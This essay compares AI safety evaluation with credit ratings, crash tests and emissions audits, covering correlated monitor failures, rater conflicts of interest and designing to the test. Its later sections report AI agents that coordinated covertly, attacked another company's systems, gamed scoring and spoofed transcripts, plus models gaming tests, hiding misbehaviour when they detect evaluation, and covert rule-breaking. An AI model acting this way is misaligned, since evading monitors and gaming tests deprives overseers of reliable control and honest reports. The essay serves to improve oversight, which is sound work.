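The two-bond formula shows that correlation matters more when each safeguard is better. For two monitors that each miss 1 attack in 100, a correlation of just 0.01 would raise the share of attacks that both miss from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000. Detecting such a small correlation takes a lot of testing, because in 50,000 test attacks the developer would expect both monitors to miss about five without the correlation and about ten with it.

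Uncertainty about the failure rates has the same effect as correlation. Suppose a developer tests three monitors on the same attacks and estimates that each misses 1 attack in 100, so all three should miss 1 in a million. But the estimate averages two possibilities: a 90% chance that the test attacks were realistic and each monitor misses 1 in 1,000, and a 10% chance that they were too easy and each misses 91 in 1,000. Even if the monitors are independent in both cases, the overall chance that all three miss an attack is about 1 in 13,000, or 75 times the developer's figure.

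Safety arguments can have the same structure as a CDO. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report drew one strong conclusion from four more moderate lines of evidence, which is similar to creating AAA securities from BBB ones. A grader should ask which single fact, if true, would undermine several of the four at once.

### Shared mistakes between language models

Building two monitors on models from different companies can make them more independent, but research on language models suggests that this helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company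 or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). After adjusting for how often accurate models agree because both are right, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves, so a judge may give the highest marks to models that share its blind spots.

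These results don't provide a correlation that a developer could use in a safety calculation, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from missing the same attack. Some of the agreement may also come from questions with a wrong answer key, where good models agree because they are right. The exams also don't involve an attacker, who would try a trick that worked on one monitor on the next. The results are still a good reason not to assume that two monitors are independent before testing them on the same planted attacks.

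Copies of one model are the extreme case, since they have the same training and therefore the same weaknesses. If a company uses 1,000 copies and an unusual instruction makes one of them misbehave, the same instruction will probably make most of the others misbehave too. Coval and colleagues make a related complaint that credit ratings don't distinguish between a company that may default because of its own bad luck and a senior tranche that fails mainly when the whole economy is doing badly. Likewise, an alignment grade based on the average rate of misbehaviour can't show whether a thousand customers would have problems on different days or all on the same day.

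### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them in separate test environments communicated through an unauthorised channel. They spent days working out how to make the test's scoring system accept results they had not earned. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack.

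Separate environments were supposed to make the agents independent, much as pooling loans from different regions was supposed to spread the risk. If each agent had decided independently, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, the chance of even ten joining would have been less than one in a million. So either each agent was far more likely than 1 in 1,000 to join, or the agents influenced each other.

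The two possibilities need different remedies. If the agents shared a disposition to attack in that situation, better isolation would stop them from coordinating but not from trying. If a few started attacking and their messages drew in the rest, isolation would have prevented most of it. Financial models make a similar distinction between a common factor, such as a recession, and contagion, in which one default makes others more likely. The messages are evidence of contagion, but they don't rule out a shared disposition. OpenAI could measure that disposition by putting fresh copies in the same situation, in a closed environment where they can't communicate with each other, and counting how many try to attack.

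The agents' behavior wasn't perfectly correlated. About 500 didn't take part, and at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious. That is some reason to think copies could check each other, but such checks would be a weak safeguard where more than half of the copies had joined in.

Some of the evidence failed along with the agents. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A monitor that reads transcripts is a separate safeguard only if the agents can't alter what it reads. If they can, the monitor is most likely to fail when the agents misbehave.

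The attack also affects how much we can infer from a clean test. If the runs are independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.25% after 1,200 runs without a failure. If the runs have a correlation of *r*, *n* of them carry about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,200 runs are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 30%. A developer would learn more by testing 100 different situations 12 times each than by testing one situation 1,200 times.

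A grader could also publish how the grade changes when its inputs change, as Coval and colleagues did. For an AI model with several safeguards, that would mean recalculating the grade with each safeguard's failure rate doubled and with a few plausible correlations between their failures. If a slight change to one input lowers the result from the top grade to a middling one, as happened with the second-round AAA tranche, the developer shouldn't advertise the top grade.

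## Choosing who rates and who pays

A bank that sold a CDO before 2008 chose the agencies that would rate it and paid them. An agency usually earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, is still the norm for credit ratings. AI developers likewise choose most of the outsiders who test their models.

### Four ways to pay for a grade

| Who pays | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
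|---|---|---|---|
| The rated party | Most credit ratings today | Everyone can see the grade for free | The rater's customer wants a high grade |
| The user | Credit ratings before the 1970s | The customer usually wants an accurate grade | Users can share the grade without paying |
| A public body | NHTSA's stars | The rater has no fee to lose | Its budget and staff depend on politicians |
| A central pool that assigns raters at random | The Gujarat experiment, below | The rated party can't pick its rater | A better rater gets no more work than a worse one |

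Credit agencies sold their ratings to investors for most of the 20th century, but around 1970 they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. The usual explanation is that photocopiers let one subscriber pass the ratings on to many others. Charging issuers solved that problem and gave small investors free ratings, and going back would mean losing both benefits.

The US Senate voted 64 to 35 in May 2010 for a system in which a board would choose which credit rating agency gave each structured product its first rating. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it. Critics objected that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for an official one.

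Letting an organization choose its rater is probably more dangerous than having it pay for the rating. Nuclear plants cover most of the NRC's budget through fees, but a plant can't withhold its fee after a bad inspection or hire a different regulator.

### How shopping inflates honest grades

Suppose three raters are honest and right on average, but each sometimes errs by one notch (one step on the scale). They rate three bonds that all deserve BBB:

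| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rating the seller publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond A | BBB+ | BBB | BBB− | BBB+ |
| Bond B | BBB− | BBB+ | BBB | BBB+ |
| Bond C | BBB | BBB− | BBB+ | BBB+ |

Suppose three raters grade the same three bonds. Each rater gives one BBB+, one BBB and one BBB−, and each gives its BBB+ to a different bond. None of the raters is lenient, but if each seller sees all three ratings of its bond and publishes only the best, a practice called rating shopping, investors see three bonds rated BBB+.

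If three raters err independently, and each is equally likely to be a notch too high, right or a notch too low, the highest of their ratings is too high 70% of the time and too low 4% of the time. On average, it is two-thirds of a notch too high. Errors of two notches would double that inflation. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp use this logic to argue that shopping inflates the ratings of complex products most, because honest raters disagree about them more.

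Publishing every rating that a seller requests would remove this inflation, since the average of the three ratings is accurate. But strict agencies would still lose business whenever sellers can go elsewhere. Over time, a strict agency has to relax its standards or shrink, even if nobody asks it to be lenient.

### Evidence from credit ratings

S&P began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P began charging too, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect a larger fee or because the bond was of lower quality. The comparison can't show which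 agency was more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict before. But if S&P had only been correcting for that, the size of the fee shouldn't have mattered.

SEC staff examined S&P, Moody's and Fitch after the mortgage crash and reported in July 2008. All three had rules to keep analysts out of fee negotiations, but the rules allowed some key participants in the rating process to discuss fees. The agencies also took no apparent steps to keep concern for market share from influencing ratings. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", and complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk.

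More competition, an obvious remedy, may make the problem worse. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied Fitch's growth from the mid-1990s. Where Fitch gained more of the market, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well. In a 2015 re-examination, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang argue that Fitch grew in industries that already differed in other ways. After allowing for this, they find no link between Fitch's growth and inflated ratings.

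Competition can also make grades more informative. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2011) examines S&P's move into rating insurers, a business the agency A.M. Best had dominated. Within each A.M. Best grade, the insurers that sought a second rating from S&P were better than average. A strict newcomer can therefore find customers among companies that want to stand out from others with the same grade. It will struggle where customers only need a grade above some threshold, as many bond sellers do.

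### The reputation argument

Agencies reply that their business depends on investors trusting them, so no single fee is worth the damage from a bad rating. This is plausible for ordinary corporate bonds, where thousands of companies pay for ratings and any one of them can leave without much effect, but less so for mortgage securities. In the SEC's sample of 642 mortgage bond deals, 12 banks accounted for about 80% of the business, so an agency that lost one of them would have lost about 7% of its deals on average.

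*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet, reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. Reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency profits most by building up trust and then inflating its ratings.

For reputation to keep a rater honest, customers must also be able to see its failures. An agency that rates safe-looking products leniently for a few years collects its fees at once, while any defaults come much later. Even the visible failures of 2008 didn't drive the three large agencies out of business, partly because many investors' rules still required their ratings.

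An AI evaluator is in a weaker position than an agency rating corporate bonds. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so an evaluator that offends one could lose a large share of its work. Severe failures are also rare, which makes it hard for an evaluator to prove that its strictness was justified.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state regulator.

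The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned the auditors at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of an audit.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
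- In the second year, they paid auditors partly by how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. Many audit firms worked under both systems, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant wasn't its customer. The difference therefore came mostly from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

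The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The effect is modest, but few studies of any grading scheme show that more accurate grades reduced the harm itself. The reduction probably depended on the regulator, which punished the most serious violations once it had readings it could trust.

The changes were introduced together, so the study can't show how much each one contributed. A grader that copied only the random assignment might benefit much less. Back-checks are also easier for smoke than for alignment, because two competent engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney. A grader would need to know how much careful teams normally disagree before penalising an AI evaluator for a result that a second team didn't reproduce.

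### Private ratings for American insurers

US life insurers provide a newer test of who should pay. Some of their bonds have private letter ratings, which an agency gives only to the issuer or a few investors. Insurers' holdings of these bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12% of their bond portfolios, according to Institutional Investor. *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (Callahan, 2025) reports that more than 80% of the private ratings insurers use come from small and mid-sized agencies.

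A user-pays system works only when the user wants an accurate rating more than a high one. An insurer loses money if a bond defaults, but it may still want a high rating for a bond it knows is risky, because regulators use the rating to decide how much capital the insurer must hold. An insurer with $100 million of BBB bonds needs about $1.5 million in capital, less than half the requirement for bonds rated BB+ or BB, according to The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

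The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, also rates some bonds itself. In 2024 its analysts looked at 109 securities that had switched from an NAIC rating to a private one. About 97% got a higher grade, and the average gain was 2.74 notches, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones, and that 17 securities rose from speculative to investment grade.

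The rating agency KBRA objects that the NAIC looked at only 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities. A sample of 109 is large enough to detect such a big gap, but it wasn't random. An insurer has most reason to seek another rating when it thinks the first was too low. Suppose the NAIC's office makes the same one-notch errors as the three honest raters above, and insurers go to private raters only when its rating is a notch too low. If they then take the best of three private ratings, they will gain an average of 1.67 notches even if no rater is lenient. The 2.74 figure is therefore good evidence of shopping but probably exaggerates how lenient private raters are in general.

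The NAIC later withdrew the report. In a notice dated 15 May (NAIC, 2025), it said that the analysis needed clarifying and that readers could misinterpret or misuse it. It did not call the 2.74 figure wrong. The Royal Gazette reported in June 2026 that no revised version had appeared.

The concern outlasted the report. In October 2025, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a warning by its researchers, *The transformation of the life insurance industry* (Aquilina, Garavito and colleagues, 2025). They found that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letters for 23% of their investments, compared with 8% for other insurers. They argue that secrecy makes it easier to shop for ratings because outsiders can't check them, and that small agencies may have commercial reasons to be generous. The paper describes these incentives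 well but doesn't measure rating inflation.

*Rating Without Market Discipline*, a working paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School, drew wide attention in June 2026. It found that privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, a gap the researchers equate to two or three notches. The loss rates were still below 1%, in years when the economy was fairly good. When bonds moved from the NAIC's office to a private agency, their grades rose more than four times as often as they fell.

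Three KBRA executives published a rebuttal (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026). They point out that the study counts write-downs in insurers' accounts instead of defaults, and treats a one-dollar write-down the same as a multimillion-dollar one. It also can't identify which agency gave each rating. Their strongest objection is that the study's estimate of missing capital assumes a two-notch error for all privately rated holdings, while its clearest evidence comes from speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about 10% of those holdings. Even that estimate, about $4 billion, is only 0.5% of the industry's capital. Another agency, Morningstar DBRS, called the conclusions "severely flawed".

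Drexler and Polacek (2026) resolve some of this in *Market Knows Best*, a later working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that estimates hidden default risk directly. They find that ratings are inflated by about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds, which contradicts the idea that the problem is mainly in speculative grades. They also find that part of the extra interest on privately rated bonds compensates investors for holding bonds that are hard to sell, so a study that treated all of it as hidden default risk would overstate the inflation.

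*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares bonds that the same company issued in the same quarter and finds that the privately rated ones had capital requirements 1.9 percentage points lower. It also shows how a sensible reform made shopping for ratings more attractive. Until 2021, AAA and A− bonds had the same capital requirement, so a better rating within that range didn't reduce the capital an insurer had to hold. The NAIC then set a separate requirement for almost every notch, and the insurers that stood to lose most bought more privately rated bonds. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that correcting for inflated ratings removes about half of the apparent improvement in the safety of insurers' portfolios.

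None of these studies identifies a dishonest rater. Egan-Jones, one of the small agencies under most scrutiny, says its public ratings in 2024 were within 0.19 notches of a major agency's across more than 1,100 issuers, according to Gilmore's *Insurers and private credit*. That is a fair defence of its public ratings, but readers can't make the same comparison for private ratings because they can't see them. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that private ratings are too high on average, perhaps by one to three notches, but it is much less certain whether shopping or leniency is the cause.

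Regulators have been slow to respond. State regulators rely on federally registered agencies "with no oversight" of their own, according to a March brief (NAIC, 2026). The NAIC had planned to let its staff challenge ratings from January 2026, but KBRA (2026) reported in June that the start had been delayed. *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* (Hilton, 2026) describes about 90 pages of comments on a separate plan to vet the agencies themselves. S&P warned that penalising agencies for disagreeing would encourage them to follow one another's ratings. This is a serious objection, because they would then repeat one another's mistakes. In the same consultation, Fitch suggested judging agencies by how often the bonds they rate default. That avoids the problem but needs years of data, which new kinds of private credit don't have.

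### Who chooses the testers of AI models

An AI evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who gives it access to the model. A developer that gives up control over one of these can still influence the evaluator through the others. METR, for example, has said that it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though some have given it free model access and computing credits. A developer that dislikes METR's findings could still offer it less access next time. The UK's AI Security Institute is publicly funded but also depends on developers to grant access voluntarily.

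FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for AI models, shows why evaluators should disclose who pays them. The research group Epoch AI built it with OpenAI's money and gave OpenAI access to most of the problems and solutions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a high score on the test. Epoch later said its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around the time of that announcement. Readers should have known about the arrangement when they saw the score, though the arrangement doesn't show that the score was wrong.

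Even evaluators whom no developer has hired need access to models. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, describes how developers' terms of use can deter independent researchers, who risk losing their accounts for tests that look like misuse. The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. That would let outsiders test released models without permission, but not unreleased models, where a warning would help most.

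In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that doubts remain about the state of the science and the field's independence. The pledge mainly improves access, since embedded evaluators could see training records and incidents that a short test before release would miss. But if the developer still picks the evaluators and can end their contract, the evaluators have the same reason to be agreeable as a rating agency, and they also work beside the people they are judging.

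The NRC has long placed inspectors inside nuclear plants, and its rules address both problems. It employs and assigns the inspectors itself, and has traditionally limited how long one can stay at the same plant. AI developers could copy this without a new law by paying into a fund controlled by a separate body that appoints and rotates the evaluators.

The Associated Press reported that six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee under the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An external auditor can also be chosen and paid by the company it audits, as auditors in Gujarat were before the experiment.

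Existing laws mostly define an auditor's independence by its ties to the company other than the audit itself. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that screens job applicants. Its rules exclude any auditor who helped build or use the software, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. Employers have wide discretion to decide that the law doesn't cover their software, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the employers without a published audit were breaking the law.

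California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators for the most capable models, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) goes further by committing developers that sign it to independent external evaluation of the most serious risks. It makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for cases where the developer, which runs the search itself, can't find a qualified evaluator.

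Assigning evaluators to AI developers entirely at random would be difficult today, because few teams can test the most capable models and some work closely with particular developers. Two parts of the Gujarat design don't need a large pool of evaluators. A second team can repeat a random sample of the first team's tests, and evaluators can receive a fixed fee regardless of the result. Developers can also register each outside evaluation before it starts and agree to publish the outcome. If a developer hired three evaluators and quoted only the best result, everyone could still see the other two.

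## Keeping the rated from designing to the test

A developer that has to publish every outside evaluation can't hide the bad ones, but it can still build its model around the tests. Companies in other industries have designed to the test in several ways. A carmaker can strengthen only the part of a car that the test hits. A bank can study a published formula and assemble a product that the formula overrates. A product can also detect that it is being tested and perform better until the test is over. A remedy for one of these often does nothing about another.

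### Improving only what the test samples

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. A car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier with only the outer quarter of its front, as it might hit a tree or a pole. The barrier was always on the driver's side. By 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles in response, and nearly three-quarters of those earned the top rating, "good".

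IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports what happened when the institute moved the barrier across. It took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the passenger's side:

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson |
| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 |

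The passenger-side crash intruded up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than the same crash on the driver's side, and 10 inches further into the Rogue's. Those two had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but still had much more intrusion on the passenger's side, so an inspector couldn't have found the difference by taking off their bumper covers.

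Carmakers could have done all this in good faith. IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that meant improving more vehicles sooner, since every car has a driver. The RAV4's good rating was also accurate for the type of crash IIHS tested.

A second pair of crashes suggests that the tests themselves caused the gap. IIHS ran an older test, which hits 40% of the car's front, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both cars did about as well as on the driver's side. Carmakers sell many of the same designs in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the older test on what is the passenger's side in the US. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so that crash was not being tested on both sides, and the RAV4 did not protect both sides equally in it.

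IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Of the 13 midsize cars in the first group, ten earned a good rating and none had a poor or marginal structure. In The Truth About Cars's *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), an IIHS engineer said many of the cars had better passenger airbags that "appear to be designed to do well in our test" and in another test the government was considering. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win IIHS's highest award, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018).

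Five of the seven small SUVs in that 2018 round were rated good, compared with one of seven two years earlier, though the two rounds tested different models. Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) lists the Ford Escape as poor. Larger SUVs had more trouble. Six of eight were rated good or acceptable that June, but FenderBender's *Crash tests reveal range of problems for midsize SUVs* (2018) describes a structural collapse and an airbag that didn't deploy. Still, carmakers improved the passenger's side once it affected the rating.

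### Choosing inputs that a formula scores too generously

Before 2008, banks that pooled mortgages knew a good deal about how the rating agencies would score a pool. Michael Lewis's *The Big Short* (2010) describes how they exploited the agencies' interest in the borrowers' average credit score. An average of about 615 was good enough, and different mixes of borrowers could produce it.

Suppose borrowers with a score of 680 have a 4% chance of defaulting, those with 615 have a 10% chance, and those with 550 have a 30% chance. Here are two pools of 1,000 equal loans:

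| Pool | Average score | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Every borrower at 615 | 615 | 100 |
| Half at 550, half at 680 | 615 | 170 |

If lenders recover half of each bad loan, the first pool loses 5% of its value and the second loses 8.5%. If junior tranches absorb the first 6% of losses, the senior tranche loses money only in the second pool.

The average hides the difference because risk rises faster at the bottom of the scale than it falls at the top. NHTSA avoids this problem in its star ratings by converting each crash-dummy reading into a chance of injury before combining the results. A rating agency could likewise estimate the risk of each loan and add up the results. Some models did work loan by loan, but Moody's had no model built for subprime loans until late 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

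Even a loan-by-loan model misses some risks, such as a borrower whose high score is based on a very short credit history. An issuer that can run the model can look for such loans without lying about any of them. Unlike rating shopping, this works even with a single, honest rater. Lewis tells the story mainly through investors who bet against the bonds, and he doesn't measure how common pools of such loans were.

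### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, in which they measured cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit, so the roads and the equipment couldn't explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

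When California's regulators followed up, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but the cars failed again. In September 2015, while the regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted installing the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Daihatsu, a small-car maker owned by Toyota, cheated in a simpler way, by testing cars that differed from the ones it sold rather than building cars that recognised a test. In April 2023, after a whistleblower came forward, it admitted altering the door linings of cars used in side-collision tests. The tests covered 88,000 vehicles. An outside committee reported in December that it had found 174 irregularities, some dating back to 1989, including tests in which a timer set off the airbag instead of the car's sensor. Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models.

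### What each remedy would have caught

| Remedy | One-sided SUVs | Uneven mortgage pools | Volkswagen's software | Daihatsu's doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret or varied tests | Yes | Yes | Only if they didn't resemble the official test | No |
| Buying the product anonymously | No | No | No | Yes |
| Measurement in use | After many crashes | After many defaults | Yes | Perhaps, after many crashes |
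| Regular protocol changes | Yes | Until issuers adapted | Only if the software missed the change | No |

Varied tests have a good record of exposing narrow improvement, as the RAV4's two results show. Complete secrecy is harder to defend, because carmakers need to know what to improve. A tester could publish the kinds of crash it uses and then pick the side and angle at random for each model. The drawback is that cars would no longer all face exactly the same test.

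The US magazine Consumer Reports buys its test cars anonymously from dealers. Buying this way would have got a tester a Daihatsu with ordinary doors, but it wouldn't have helped with Volkswagen, because the software was in every car.

Measurement in use has produced the best single result, since road tests of a few cars revealed pollution that years of laboratory tests had missed. Since 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. But the method suits pollution better than crashes or defaults, because a car pollutes on every trip, while evidence on crashes and defaults comes only after people have been hurt or lost money.

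Penalties have a poor record of preventing companies from designing to the test. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over software that controlled pollution in the official test but not on the highway, and paid $83.4 million in civil penalties. Volkswagen began work on its own software about eight years later. Cummins, one of the original seven, agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over similar allegations about pickup engines, without admitting wrongdoing. Penalties probably deter some companies, but a company that doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to worry about them.

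Regular protocol changes work well against narrow improvement. All 18 midsize SUVs in IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* were rated good in the old side test, but in a tougher version, two were rated only acceptable and six marginal. But the changes come with a delay, which can be long. Five years passed between the first small overlap ratings and the first for the passenger's side, and people are still driving the cars from those years.

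### Fitting an AI model to its tests

All of these behaviours have counterparts in AI. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, customised for conversation, on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. It came second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, so this was less serious than what Daihatsu did with its doors, but it misled readers in the same way. A grader can prevent this by testing through an ordinary customer account.

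Scoring formulas have proved easy to exploit. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that University of California researchers built to attack the scoring software instead of doing the work. It got 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth without solving a single task. The researchers wanted to show that the scores can't be trusted without checking how a model got them.

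Models also game tests without being asked to. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models exploited gaps in the scoring across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap is wide enough that the ranking of the extremes is probably real, but these results don't show whether the low rates hold outside a test.

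Narrow improvement is harder to spot, because training a model not to lie in one kind of situation may or may not make it more honest in others. A developer can check by training against one kind of misbehaviour and testing for others, the equivalent of moving the crash barrier. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 collaboration with OpenAI, did this with 26 tests of covert rule-breaking. Training against a single type cut the rate of rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4% across the whole set, a much better result than the RAV4's. However, statements by o3 that it was being tested also rose from 2.3% to 4.5% of cases, and the researchers think this accounts for part of the improvement.

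### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters for more than rankings. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, points out that developers' capability thresholds also depend on test results.

The simplest way to measure whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. In a 2025 study summarised in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using software. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The models also tended to answer "test" too often. This method measures what a model can do when asked, which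 may be more than it does unprompted.

Researchers can instead read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and count how often it mentions a test unprompted. This method misses anything the model doesn't write down.

Anthropic also has an investigator review each audit transcript with tools for reading the model's internal signals. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. A grader would need to know both to correct a score.

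Most available measures of evaluation awareness show it rising. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes how the company tests its models and where the tests fall short. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that more capable models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and contrived obstacles, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Even simulations based on real conversations can look artificial if their tools are poorly simulated. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

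Anthropic concedes that its own figures may be too low. In its 2026 risk report, quoted in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so a high rate of test awareness doesn't by itself make a grade wrong. To find out whether it has, researchers have to change whether the model takes the situation for a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

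In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it came from a few days' work on one setting, and peralice later became less sure how to interpret it. Fable 5.2 also still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws.

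Anthropic has instead altered signals inside the model. According to a system card passage quoted on Igor Ivanov's Shortform, damping one signal associated with testing produced moderately more misaligned behaviour, while damping random signals had a much smaller effect. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card says that awareness of being tested has had modest effects on behaviour so far.

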